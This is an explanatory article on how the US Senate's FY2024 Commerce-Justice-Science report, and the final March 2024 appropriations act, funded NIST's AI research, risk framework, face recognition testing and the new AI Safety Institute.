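# The US Senate's FY2024 Commerce-Justice-Science Report and the Funding of NIST's AI Work

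## How Congress funds NIST, and its AI work before July 2023

On 13 July 2023 the US Senate Appropriations Committee issued Senate Report 118-62, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023). The report explains the committee's plan for funding the Departments of Commerce and Justice and several science agencies in fiscal year (FY) 2024, which ran from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024. Two paragraphs in its more than 200 pages concern artificial intelligence (AI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They set out how much the agency could spend on AI and what it should do about standards, testing and risk. Their effect depended on how Congress funds agencies like NIST and on the standing of a committee report, which is not a law.

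NIST is an agency of the Commerce Department that Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its staff maintain units of measurement, develop test methods and help industry write technical standards. NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary because the agency cannot license an AI product, order a company to run a test or fine one that refuses. Companies follow the guidance because customers expect it or because they find it useful. Others can make NIST's documents binding. Congress has made certain NIST computer-security standards mandatory for federal agencies, and any buyer can write a NIST document into a contract.

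One account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), funds NIST's laboratories and its AI work. It received $953 million in FY2023, out of about $1.63 billion for NIST. Most of the rest went to construction and programmes for manufacturers.

### From the President's request to the law

The yearly cycle begins with the President's budget request. Each agency supports it with a budget justification, which explains how the agency would use the money. Members of Congress then ask the appropriations subcommittees for a sum for a programme, money for a named outside project (an earmark), or particular wording in the bill or its report. A subcommittee sometimes takes wording that a member wanted in the bill and puts a version of it in the report instead, according to *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne, 2023), an overview for the Congressional Research Service (CRS).

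The Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill funds NIST. In each chamber, the subcommittee drafts the bill and an accompanying report, and the full committee can amend both. Members cannot amend the report directly on the floor because it is the committee's own document, but they can change the bill in ways that override it.

Negotiators from the two Appropriations Committees then settle on a single text and write a joint explanatory statement. If they work through a formal conference committee, the statement comes with the conference report. Often the chambers trade amendments instead. The statement then usually goes into the Congressional Record, and Congress adds a clause to the act giving the statement the same effect as one from a conference committee. Section 4 of the FY2023 act is such a clause, according to the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mr. Leahy* (2022).

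The negotiators use the statement to resolve conflicts between the House and Senate reports. If they do not address a point, they generally expect the agency to follow the original committee instruction. In the agriculture part of the FY2023 statement, for example, they wrote that the House report's language carried the same weight as their own unless they had contradicted it. A committee report's paragraph about NIST can therefore still apply even if the final text does not repeat it, but the negotiators can also rewrite or cancel it.

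The amounts also change between the President's request and the final act. *Overview of FY2023 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2023) lists a request of $88.8 billion for the whole CJS bill, a House committee bill of $86.5 billion, a Senate bill of $87.5 billion and a final act of $84.7 billion, less than any of the three. The Senate committee did not formally report its bills that year, but its chair published drafts. NIST had to look to the explanatory statement and the House report for its instructions, according to the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

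If Congress has not passed a full bill by 1 October, it can keep agencies running with a continuing resolution, usually at the previous year's funding level. In recent years Congress has typically attached no explanatory text to these resolutions, even when one lasts the whole year. Agencies then have to work out how far the committees' reports still fit the money they have.

### Lump sums and the legal force of report language

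The statute normally gives STRS a single lump sum with a few conditions. Until the early twentieth century, appropriations acts tended to be far more detailed, listing many purposes and amounts. During the First World War, the Appropriations Committees decided that some agencies needed more freedom to respond to events. As lump sums grew, the committees came to rely on reports for the detail, with an informal understanding that agencies would consult them before moving money. This arrangement suits a laboratory agency like NIST because it can shift funds between research programmes without waiting for a new law.

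It also means that most of the detail is not law. Under the Constitution, both chambers must pass a text and present it to the President before it can bind anyone, and they do not vote on the reports. *Regular Appropriations Acts*, a CRS legal analysis (Stiff 2021), describes a lawsuit over this kind of detail. In 2013 Congress appropriated $500,000 for a review of how the FBI had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. In the explanatory statement, the negotiators told the FBI to report its findings and to consider new evidence. Plaintiffs who thought the FBI had ignored such evidence sued and lost. The court reasoned that the act funded a review but imposed no duty to produce a report on it.

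The leading case is *Lincoln v. Vigil*, decided in 1993. According to a teaching edition of the ruling (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013), the Indian Health Service received one lump sum a year for all its activities. It used some of the money to run a programme for disabled Native American children in the Southwest, which Congress had never specifically authorised. In 1985 the Service closed the programme and moved the resources to a similar national one. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges could not review that choice, because the division of a lump sum is a matter for the agency's discretion. It also held that indications in committee reports of how the money should be spent "do not establish any legal requirements on the agency". Under this rule, NIST breaks no law if it does not follow a committee's request for AI research and spends the STRS money on another purpose that the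 statute allows.

Congress can make part of an existing document binding if the act itself clearly refers to that part and requires agencies to follow it. Stiff calls this incorporation by reference, and doubts that the usual section 4 clause achieves it, since the clause only treats one non-binding text like another. Congress has used more explicit wording for earmarks. For each agriculture account with earmarks in FY2023, it wrote into the act that the money "shall be for the purposes, and in the amounts" listed in a table in the explanatory statement. Such wording makes a grant to a named university a legal obligation, but a paragraph on AI research in the same statement is still only an expectation.

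Committees show how firmly they expect an agency to act by their choice of verb. "Encourages" and "urges" leave the agency room, while "directs" and "shall" are meant as instructions. Committees can also set minimum or maximum amounts of money. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), the legal manual of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, covers these limits in its sixth chapter. "Not less than" a sum sets a minimum, and in a statute it reserves that money for the named purpose. "Up to" a sum sets a maximum, so the agency may spend less, or nothing, and use the balance elsewhere in the account.

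The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations* explains that an agency violates the Antideficiency Act if it exceeds a spending cap set in a statute. No such law backs a cap that appears only in a committee report. A cap in a report is therefore about the weakest form of support a committee can attach to a sum of money, and the Senate committee used that form for AI in July 2023 when it wrote "up to".

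### Why agencies usually comply

Agencies come back to the same committees for money every year. In one report on a CJS bill, the House committee warned that it could write the limits into law and take away an agency's freedom to reallocate funds if the agency failed to show "comity and respect." Aherne knows of no systematic review of how often agencies comply, but cites a 2018 study by Laura Dolbow, which found that one agency, the Food and Drug Administration, had followed most of the directives it received.

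A second pressure comes from the rules on reprogramming, which means moving money between programmes within one account. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress cannot pass a statute requiring a committee's approval for such a move, but it can require notice and a waiting period. Agencies also observe informal limits with no basis in statute. GAO considers agencies legally free to disregard these limits but unlikely to do so.

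Section 505 of the CJS bill sets the notice rule for NIST. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's report, an agency must write to the committee at least 15 days before it moves more than $500,000 or 10 percent of a programme's funds, whichever is less. For a $4 million programme, the threshold is $400,000. An agency must also give notice before it creates a new office or substantially expands a programme, even if the sums are below the threshold.

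The reprogramming rules indirectly give report language some legal effect. The committee measures a reprogramming against the purposes set out in the bill and the explanatory statement, or in the President's request where the committee has given no direction. NIST may depart from those purposes, but above the threshold it must first notify the appropriators, who also control its next budget.

### Authorised and appropriated sums

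Congress also passes authorising acts, which set up programmes and often state how much Congress may later appropriate for them, but stating an amount does not release any money. A legal opinion on the Medical and Public Health Law Site describes such an act as "basically a directive to the Congress itself", which Congress can follow, exceed or undercut when it appropriates.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act, shows the difference. In it Congress told NIST to support measurement research and technical standards for AI, and to develop a voluntary risk management framework within two years. It authorised the following sums for NIST's work under the act:

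| Fiscal year | Authorised for NIST's AI work |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $64.00 million |
| 2022 | $70.40 million |
| 2023 | $77.44 million |
| 2024 | $85.18 million |
| 2025 | $93.70 million |

The amounts grow by 10 percent each year and total about $391 million, but that act alone did not allow NIST to spend any of it. NIST's AI funding depended on the STRS lump sum, the instructions in the explanatory statement, and the agency's own decisions about how to divide the account.

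### NIST's AI work at the start of 2023

For FY2023 the negotiators gave NIST's AI work at least $4 million more than in FY2022, though they set this minimum in an explanatory statement. The authorised sum rose by more, $7 million, between the same two years. The negotiators also told NIST to build resources for testing and comparing AI systems, and to continue developing a framework for managing AI risks.

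NIST published that framework, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), on 26 January 2023, about five weeks after the statement appeared in the Congressional Record. It is guidance for organisations that build or use AI, and it divides their work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and an organisation's general attitude to risk, and applies across the other three. "Map" means working out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it might harm. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding which to deal with first and acting on them.

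NIST also described a trustworthy AI system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. It warned that these characteristics can conflict, and it did not prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept. It acknowledged that the field lacked agreed, dependable ways to measure many of these characteristics. The "measure" function therefore relied on tests that researchers had yet to develop, the kind of work the FY2023 instruction on testing was meant to support.

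How much money NIST had for its AI work is hard to determine. The Senate committee later used the "fiscal year 2023 enacted level" for AI as a benchmark in its report, but gave no dollar figure for it there. The FY2023 floor does not provide one either, because the negotiators defined it as an increase over FY2022. It is also unclear whether "enacted level" means the minimum the negotiators set or the larger amount NIST may have assigned to AI when it divided up its lump sum.

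An estimate could come from NIST's budget justifications or the federal tables of AI research spending, but it would depend on what their compilers counted as AI. For example, the Senate committee placed face recognition testing under the AI heading but gave it a separate "up to" clause. The $77.44 million in the 2020 act is for the right agency, subject and year, but it is only the amount Congress authorized itself to appropriate. The baseline therefore has no single official dollar figure for checking whether NIST later spent more or less.

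## What the Senate report of July 2023 recommended

Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired the subcommittee that drafted the Senate's FY2024 CJS bill. The full Appropriations Committee approved the bill 28 to 1 on 13 July 2023, with Bill Hagerty of Tennessee opposed. Morera Lohr (2023), in *FY24 Appropriations Update*, a Computing Research Association post, called it unusual that the senators finished before their House counterparts had released a bill.

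The committee had less to spend than the year before. In early June, to end a dispute over the federal debt limit, Congress had passed the Fiscal Responsibility Act. It capped FY2024 discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, at $1.59 trillion. The CJS bill's share was $71.7 billion, a cut of 14.4 percent, according to the *Analysis of the Senate FY 2024 Commerce, Justice, Science and Related Agencies* by the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA). The committee was able to spend a little more by classing some items, including $50 million for construction at NIST, as emergency spending, which does not count against the cap.

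### The totals for NIST

The Senate Appropriations Committee's report lists its recommendation alongside the FY2023 level and the President's request. The figures below are in millions of dollars and exclude $40 million that NIST's laboratories received in FY2023 from a separate disaster relief act.

| Account | FY2023 enacted | FY2024 request | Senate recommendation | Change from FY2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
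| STRS (laboratories, including AI) | 953.0 | 994.9 | 1,021.3 | +68.3 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 374.9 | 212.0 | 0 |
| Construction | 462.3 | 262.1 | 214.5 | −247.7 |
| NIST as a whole | 1,627.3 | 1,632.0 | 1,447.8 | −179.5 |

On these figures, NIST's total budget would fall by 11 percent, while its laboratory account would rise by 7 percent, to $26.3 million above the request. Morera Lohr reported both changes in roughly these terms. Both result mainly from earmarks. In FY2023 Congress included $332.3 million for outside building projects in NIST's construction account, and the Senate committee recommended only $80.2 million for such projects in FY2024. Without the earmarks in the laboratory and construction accounts, NIST's total would have risen by $16.3 million, or about 1.3 percent.

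### Earmarks and core laboratory funding

In the laboratory account, by contrast, earmarks rose from $62.5 million to $118.8 million, for 46 projects, most of them at universities. The largest was $10 million for a materials and steel manufacturing centre at Arkansas State University. Others would pay for cancer research laboratories in Mississippi, an electron microscope in Washington State and river water monitoring. None of the project titles mentions AI. The projects closest to AI are robotics equipment at the University of Tulsa and a Michigan centre that would develop standards for automated driving in winter weather.

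NIST has to oversee these grants but cannot spend the money on its own programmes. The committee also gave the earmarks firmer legal protection than it gave anything it wrote about AI. The bill itself, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *S. 2321* (2023), reserved $118,795,000 of the STRS lump sum for the projects in the report's table and barred NIST from moving that money to any other purpose. The bill's paragraphs on NIST do not mention AI.

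What NIST could spend on its own work is the STRS appropriation minus the earmarks, or its core laboratory funding:

| $ millions | FY2023 enacted | FY2024 request | Senate recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRS appropriation | 953.0 | 994.9 | 1,021.3 |
| Earmarks | 62.5 | 0.0 | 118.8 |
| Core laboratory funding | 890.5 | 994.9 | 902.5 |

Core funding therefore rises by $12.0 million, or 1.3 percent, and earmarks account for the other $56.3 million of the apparent increase.

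NIST's *President's FY 2024 Budget Request To Congress*, a short summary, lists no congressionally directed spending (earmarks) for FY2024. The full version, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress* (2023), shows how the request was calculated. NIST started from $953.0 million, subtracted the $62.5 million of earmarks, and added $35.8 million for inflation and $68.7 million for new or larger programmes. Because the request contained no earmarks, the whole $994.9 million was for NIST's own use. The Senate recommendation was $26.3 million higher than the request, but it would have left the laboratories with $92.5 million less than the request would have.

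The $12.0 million increase also covered only about a third of the $35.8 million that NIST had budgeted for inflation, some $23 million of which was for pay rises. If NIST's estimate was right, the laboratories would have had to do slightly less in FY2024 than in FY2023, even with a larger core budget.

More than four-fifths of the $68 million increase was for outside projects, and the committee had capped AI at the previous year's level. Some readers at the time took the $68 million at face value. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, published a tracker of AI provisions in the year's appropriations bills. In its introduction, FAS wrote that both chambers were significantly increasing funds for AI research at several science agencies, including NIST, and gave $68 million as the Senate's increase for NIST's "measurement labs and research". A reader would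 reasonably conclude that the laboratories would grow by 7 percent and that AI would share in the growth. The tracker's table was more accurate. Its Senate entry includes only the instruction that NIST should continue its work on AI standards and the risk framework, with no amount.

FAS may have taken the $68 million figure from the senators. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2024 Appropriations Bill* (2023), a press summary issued on the day of the vote, gives the same figure for "measurement labs and research" and says the money will spur advances in fields such as AI, quantum information science and carbon dioxide removal. It does not mention that earmarks had nearly doubled. Specialists have since become more careful with NIST's accounts. AIP's budget tracker for the agency, *FY2024 National Institute of Standards and Technology*,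 leaves earmarks out of most of its figures. A year later, writing about the FY2025 bill, the Computing Research Association warned that earmarks make like-for-like comparisons of NIST's budget difficult (CRA 2024).

### The $12 million for critical and emerging technologies

The rise in core funding, exactly $12,000,000, equals one increase in the committee's report. Under the heading "Critical and Emerging Technologies", the committee noted that foreign competitors were paying more attention to international standards. It wanted NIST to work with companies to keep the United States in a leading position, and provided $12 million above the FY2023 level for that purpose. If NIST had followed this instruction in full, it could not have increased funding for any other programme without cutting something else.

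It is less clear whether AI would have benefited, because the committee did not list the technologies it meant. NIST had used the same label in its budget request, which asked for $20 million, split equally among AI, quantum science, biotechnology and advanced communications. The same split of the $12 million would have given AI $3 million. But NIST had wanted its $20 million for research partnerships and testbeds as well as standards, while the committee wrote only about standards. The committee's money could very likely have been used to send more NIST experts to the international committees that draft AI standards, but probably not to build a new facility for testing AI systems.

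### Money for AI: "up to" last year's level

The AI text comes a little earlier, between entries on genomic data and forensic science. The committee begins by providing "up to the fiscal year 2023 enacted level to expand" NIST's AI research and measurement science.

It is hard to see how NIST was meant to expand its AI work on a flat budget. The amount was a maximum, and with costs rising it would buy less than it had in FY2023. A programme can grow without more money if the agency finishes one project and starts a broader one, or if outside partners contribute, but the committee suggested neither. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the word "expand" was carried over from FY2023, when negotiators had increased AI funding.

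The committee treated NIST's greenhouse gas measurements the same way as its AI work. It provided up to the FY2023 amount for them and, in the same sentence, asked the agency to expand its network of sensors to new locations. Asking for more work without more money looks more like a drafting habit in a tight year than a judgement about AI in particular.

Even so, the committee treated AI less favourably than several other areas of NIST's work. It recommended "no less than" the FY2023 level for cybersecurity, forensic science and climate measurement. It set a ceiling for quantum science, as it did for AI, but at the level of the President's request, which left room for the extra $5 million NIST wanted. NIST had also asked for an extra $5 million for AI, but the AI ceiling left no room for that increase. NIST had planned to use the money to add technical expertise in its laboratories and to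 create a NIST AI Collaborative Institute, which would set up testbeds for regular benchmarking of AI systems.

Because the ceiling was only report language, NIST could still have spent more on AI by moving money from another laboratory programme. If the amount exceeded the notice threshold, though, NIST would have had to notify the senators who had just asked for a limit, which would have been awkward.

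### Standards, metrics and tools

In the second sentence, the committee uses a stronger verb and "directs" NIST to produce standards, metrics and tools that public bodies, companies and universities can use in their work with AI. The committee says people should be able to use these to train and test AI systems, model how the systems behave, and compare one system with another.

To train an AI system, developers need data of known quality. To test it, they need a task and a way to score the result. To compare two systems fairly, they must run both on the same task under the same conditions, preferably with examples new to both. Modelling behaviour is the least clearly defined of the four. It could mean predicting how a system will respond to inputs outside the test, which buyers most want to know and a single score rarely shows.

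The work suited NIST, which had spent decades on similar measurement problems. The committee did not say which systems or characteristics should come first, how many tools it expected or when it expected them, so NIST could have satisfied the instruction with a large benchmarking programme or a few technical papers.

### The risk management framework

The third sentence also directs NIST to "continue the multi-stakeholder process of developing a framework" that addresses threats to the reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of AI systems. "Multi-stakeholder" means that companies, researchers, civil society groups and government bodies all take part in the drafting.

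NIST had published that framework, the AI RMF, nearly six months earlier. In its March budget submission, NIST told Congress that it had released version 1.0 and a companion playbook after a process that began with a public request for information in July 2021 and included two drafts and three workshops. The committee did not mention the publication or the framework's name.

One explanation is that the committee's staff carried the sentence over from the year before. The FY2023 negotiators had used very similar words when the framework was still unfinished. Appropriations staff write hundreds of such paragraphs under time pressure and often start from the previous text. A few paragraphs later, the committee praised efforts to get more organisations to adopt the "NIST Cybersecurity Framework", so it was willing to name a finished NIST product when it meant one.

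The committee may also have meant its wording literally. The label "version 1.0" implies later versions, and a voluntary framework for a technology that changes this quickly needs regular revision. The committee asked NIST to continue a process rather than deliver a document, and NIST could reasonably have read this as support for updates, guidance for particular industries and further public meetings.

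The wording almost certainly came from the earlier statement, but staff can keep an old sentence on purpose, so its origin does not settle what the senators intended. The committee's report does not explain the wording, and NIST could have complied in much the same way under either reading, by continuing its revisions and consultations. The sentence cannot support the claim that the Senate asked for a new framework in July 2023, or that its report led to the existing one.

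### The Facial Recognition Vendor Test

The second and longer of the two AI paragraphs is about a single NIST service, the Facial Recognition Vendor Test. Developers submit face recognition software, and NIST runs it on image collections that it does not share. In one-to-one tests, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In other tests, it searches a large gallery for a match to one photograph, as when police try to identify a suspect.

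NIST counts false matches, where the software treats two different people as the same person, and false non-matches, where it fails to recognise one person in two photographs. A developer can reduce either error by making the software stricter or more lenient, but this increases the other. NIST therefore compares products at a fixed rate of false matches and measures how many genuine matches each one misses. A good score shows that the software is accurate on NIST's images, but it is not a licence to sell the product or a judgement on whether a police force or an airport should use it.

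The committee described the test as an important resource for developers and a critical step towards responsible use. It encouraged NIST to keep up with growing demand and to make several improvements:

- **More varied test images**, with a more diverse combination of demographic groups and environmental settings. In 2019 NIST had found that many algorithms made far more false matches for some groups than for others, and poor lighting can also reduce accuracy.
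- **Educational material.** The committee did not specify the audience.
- **Image quality standards for data collection.** A blurred or badly framed photograph can cause an error that has little to do with the software.
- **Tests of privacy technology that protects templates.** A template is the set of numbers that the software computes from a face and stores for later comparisons. People can change a stolen password but not their faces, so developers look for ways to make a stolen template useless.
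- **Larger testing infrastructure** to support the other improvements.

The committee again provided up to the FY2023 level for all of this. It used "encourages" throughout, so NIST had more freedom to decline than it did under the sentences on tools and the risk framework. Collecting varied images with people's consent is slow and expensive, and NIST would have had to find the money while also serving more developers.

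### What the committee left out

The report's AI text contains no mention of an AI safety institute and no instruction to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The administration did not announce such an institute until November 2023, so the committee had not rejected one. The closest proposal before the committee was the AI Collaborative Institute in NIST's request, which was a plan for testbeds and benchmarks.

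The report does not set aside a separate sum for the AI RMF either. NIST would have funded the framework from the same capped amount as the research, standards and testing tools, and would have decided how to divide the money. An official therefore could not have cited the report to defend the framework's budget against another AI project.

The committee set no deadline for NIST to report on AI, though it did for other subjects in the NIST section. It wanted a progress report on climate data in building standards within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and findings from a study of firefighters' exposure to certain industrial chemicals within 180 days of the study's completion. It also asked NIST for a detailed spending plan for its highest-priority laboratory programmes, broken down by programme, project or activity. That plan might have shown the senators how much NIST intended to spend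 on AI, provided that NIST counted AI among its highest priorities and listed it separately.

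## From the Senate report to the law of March 2024

The House subcommittee that drafts the CJS bill approved its version on 14 July 2023, a day after the Senate committee approved its own. *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2023) reports that the full House committee never met to amend the bill, and that the subcommittee's chair, Hal Rogers, introduced it himself as H.R. 5893. The closest equivalent to a House committee report that year is the House Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Materials for the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, dated the end of October.

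### Floors in the House version

The House text provides "no less than $15,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, to help make the United States a global leader in AI innovation. It also directs NIST to continue the AI work that Congress recommended in the FY2023 act.

The House committee thus set a minimum, while the Senate committee had set a maximum. Without a dollar figure for the FY2023 level, it is hard to say whether the $15 million was an increase, a freeze or a cut, but it would at least have given Congress a number to check.

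The House committee set a second minimum, $20 million for critical and emerging technologies, citing China's efforts in the same fields. The heading and sum matched NIST's budget request, so the committee probably meant to fund that request in full, including its $5 million for AI. But the House bill would have raised NIST's core laboratory funding by only $10.9 million, and the agency would have had to take the rest from existing programmes. The committee withdrew support from NIST's greenhouse gas measurements, its climate change centre and its diversity initiative, which could have freed some of that money.

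The House text is more up to date than the Senate's on the AI RMF. It commends NIST for completing the framework and encourages the agency to build on its work assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems. It has no counterpart to the Senate's paragraph on the Facial Recognition Vendor Test, but it directs NIST to test technologies that verify or estimate a person's age, in order to protect children online.

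### New duties under Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. He gave the Commerce Department a long list of tasks, many of them for NIST. NIST (2024) listed most of NIST's main tasks in slides for its outside advisory committee. The deadlines below are calculated from the number of days the order allowed for each task.

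| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report on ways to authenticate, label and detect AI-generated content | 26 June 2024 |
| Companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | 26 July 2024 |
| Secure software guidance for generative AI and dual-use models | 26 July 2024 |
| Guidelines for red teaming AI systems | 26 July 2024 |
| Plan for international work on AI standards | 26 July 2024 |
| Guidelines for evaluating differential privacy | 29 October 2024 |
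| Guidance on authenticating content | 180 days after the report on the subject |
| Report to the President on actions under the standards plan | 180 days after the plan |

Dual-use models here are very capable general-purpose models that someone could use to cause serious harm. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Differential privacy is a mathematical technique for publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about any individual member.

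A President can assign work to an agency by executive order, but only Congress can appropriate money for it. NIST sent Congress its FY2024 request in March 2023, seven months before the executive order on AI, and neither chamber's text on NIST mentions the order. Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) compared the agency's new list of tasks with its staff of about 3,400, who also had to cover cybersecurity, quantum computing and many other areas.

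In November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit in the United Kingdom, the Commerce Department announced that NIST would also host a US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The institute had no appropriation of its own. Congress had not passed a CJS bill, and continuing resolutions held the department at FY2023 funding levels, so NIST had to start the institute with money it already had.

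### The letters asking for $10 million

On 5 January 2024 four senators wrote to Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate subcommittee. Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota are Republicans, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Maria Cantwell of Washington are Democrats. The letter, on the website of the Office of Senator Todd Young (2024), asks for $10 million to establish the institute. The senators understood that NIST would use the money to:

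- hire experts in red teaming and in evaluating what AI systems can do;
- speed up its work on testing environments;
- help set up a joint research centre on evaluation techniques and AI safety;
- support a consortium through which companies and other outside groups would take part in the institute's work.

Some accounts name the wrong senators as signers of the letter. Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024), a law firm's note, lists Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and omits Cantwell. The firm seems to have assumed that the letter came from the four senators leading the chamber's work on AI, who included Schumer. He did not sign it, although he later took credit for the funding. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* lists the correct four.

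Six House members, led by Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sent a companion letter in February. They asked for an "additional" $10 million, according to Stevens' office (*Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). The senators had not used that word, but they had asked the subcommittee to "include" the sum in the bill, and both letters can naturally be read as requests for new money.

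### The text Congress enacted

The negotiators released their bill on 3 March 2024. President Biden signed it as the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024 (Public Law 118-42) on 9 March, more than five months into the fiscal year. The text on AI is in the joint explanatory statement, which senators placed in the Congressional Record as *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024).

The negotiators' agreement provides at least the FY2023 enacted level for NIST's AI research and measurement science and its responsibilities under the executive order. It allows up to $10 million, "within the funds provided", to establish the AI Safety Institute.

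The negotiators had taken the form of the limit from the House and the amount from the Senate. The Senate's maximum became a minimum, so NIST could spend more on AI than it had in FY2023, but the minimum did not rise. It now had to cover more work, because the negotiators had included the tasks in the executive order along with the research NIST was already doing.

Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute, but the phrase "within the funds provided" meant that it was not adding this sum to NIST's budget. The money would come out of other AI work if NIST kept its AI spending at the floor, or out of other laboratory work, such as cybersecurity or materials science, if NIST raised its AI spending. A Democratic staff member of the House Science Committee made this point at the time to FedScoop, whose *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases*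 reported that the institute's funding was not the extra $10 million the bipartisan group had asked for, and that other research might shrink to pay for it.

This distinction soon disappeared from public statements. The four senators omitted the words "up to" when they welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" in a press release, *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). A coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups did the same in an April letter on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (2024).

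### Which Senate instructions survived

The negotiators also wrote that the Senate report carried the same weight as their own statement except where they had contradicted it. They replaced the Senate's ceiling on AI funding but left in place the report's instruction to produce standards, metrics and tools for AI and its encouragement to improve the Facial Recognition Vendor Test.

The sentence about continuing to develop a risk management framework survived in the same way, although NIST had published the framework fourteen months earlier. It made more sense in March 2024 than it had in July 2023, because the executive order had since required NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. An official could fairly describe that work as a continuation of the process the senators had in mind.

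The negotiators dropped the Senate's $12 million increase for critical and emerging technologies and encouraged NIST to pursue the work within its existing funds. The Senate's request for more effort on international standards therefore remained, but without the only new money that the Senate committee had attached to it.

### The final figures

Including earmarks, the final act provided more for the laboratory account (STRS) than either chamber's bill proposed. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026), by NIST's budget officials, lists $1,080.0 million for STRS, of which $222.8 million was for earmarks and $857.2 million was for NIST's own research. The table compares the final act with the earlier versions, in millions of dollars.

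| | FY2023 enacted | Senate, July 2023 | House, H.R. 5893 | FY2024 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRS appropriation | 953.0 | 1,021.3 | 1,019.9 | 1,080.0 |
| STRS earmarks | 62.5 | 118.8 | 118.5 | 222.8 |
| Core laboratory funding | 890.5 | 902.5 | 901.4 | 857.2 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 237.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction, with earmarks | 462.3 | 214.5 | 220.0 | 168.0 |
| NIST as a whole | 1,627.3 | 1,447.8 | 1,476.9 | 1,460.0 |
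| AI research | no figure given | up to FY2023 level | at least 15.0 | at least FY2023 level |
| AI Safety Institute | – | – | – | up to 10.0, from existing funds |
| Critical and emerging technologies | no figure given | 12.0 increase | at least 20.0 | encouraged, from existing funds |

Core laboratory funding fell by $33.3 million, or 3.7 percent, from FY2023. The House and Senate had each proposed a small increase, to about $902 million, but the final act provided about $45 million less than either had proposed.

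Earmarks account for much of the difference. Each chamber had its own list, worth a little under $119 million. The final $222.8 million is close to the sum of the two lists, so the negotiators probably kept most of both. Compared with the Senate's figures, they raised the STRS total by $58.7 million and earmarks by $104.0 million, so core funding fell by $45.3 million. Without earmarks, the negotiators might have set a lower total, so NIST would not necessarily have received this money.

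If NIST had spent the full $10 million on the institute, it would have had $847.2 million for everything else its laboratories did, 4.9 percent less than in FY2023. Inflation strained the budget further. NIST had budgeted $35.8 million for it, slightly more than the overall cut in laboratory funding.

### The dispute over whether it was enough

In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, Schumer's office called the $10 million for the institute a "strong down payment" that would help carry out the executive order. Schumer argued that the government needed guardrails for AI to keep the country's lead in the technology while dealing with the risks. The institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers places to study new risks.

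The senators' letter had made a similar argument about value for money, calling the institute a "pivotal and cost-effective strategy" for keeping American leadership in AI and for working with other countries on safety. A budget of $10 million was reasonable for hiring a first group of specialists and showing foreign partners that the United States was taking part, but it was small for testing the products of companies that were spending billions.

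Critics focused on NIST's total budget. In Axios' *Congress misses the mark on science and tech funding* (2024), Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists asked how NIST could carry out both its instructions from Congress and the executive order after a cut of nearly 12 percent. Joseph Hoefer, who led AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, called the funding level a "huge setback".

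The 12 percent figure exaggerates the loss to NIST's own work because it includes earmarks and, apparently, the supplementary money NIST received in FY2023. Without the supplement, the fall is 10 percent, and most of that reflects a drop of about $252 million in earmarks for other institutions' buildings. With all earmarks removed, NIST's budget fell about 6 percent, from $1,232.5 million to $1,157.0 million. *Many Science Agencies Cut in Final FY24 Budget* (Ambrose, 2024) puts the cut at 8 percent, apparently from a higher starting figure. By any of these measures, NIST had less money for its own work in the year its AI duties expanded.

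Congress made its deepest cut to the programmes for NIST's own buildings, reducing their funding by about a third, to $87.8 million, although NIST had made repairs a top priority in its request. Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024) reported a maintenance backlog of nearly $900 million and $303 million of earmarks in the same budget.

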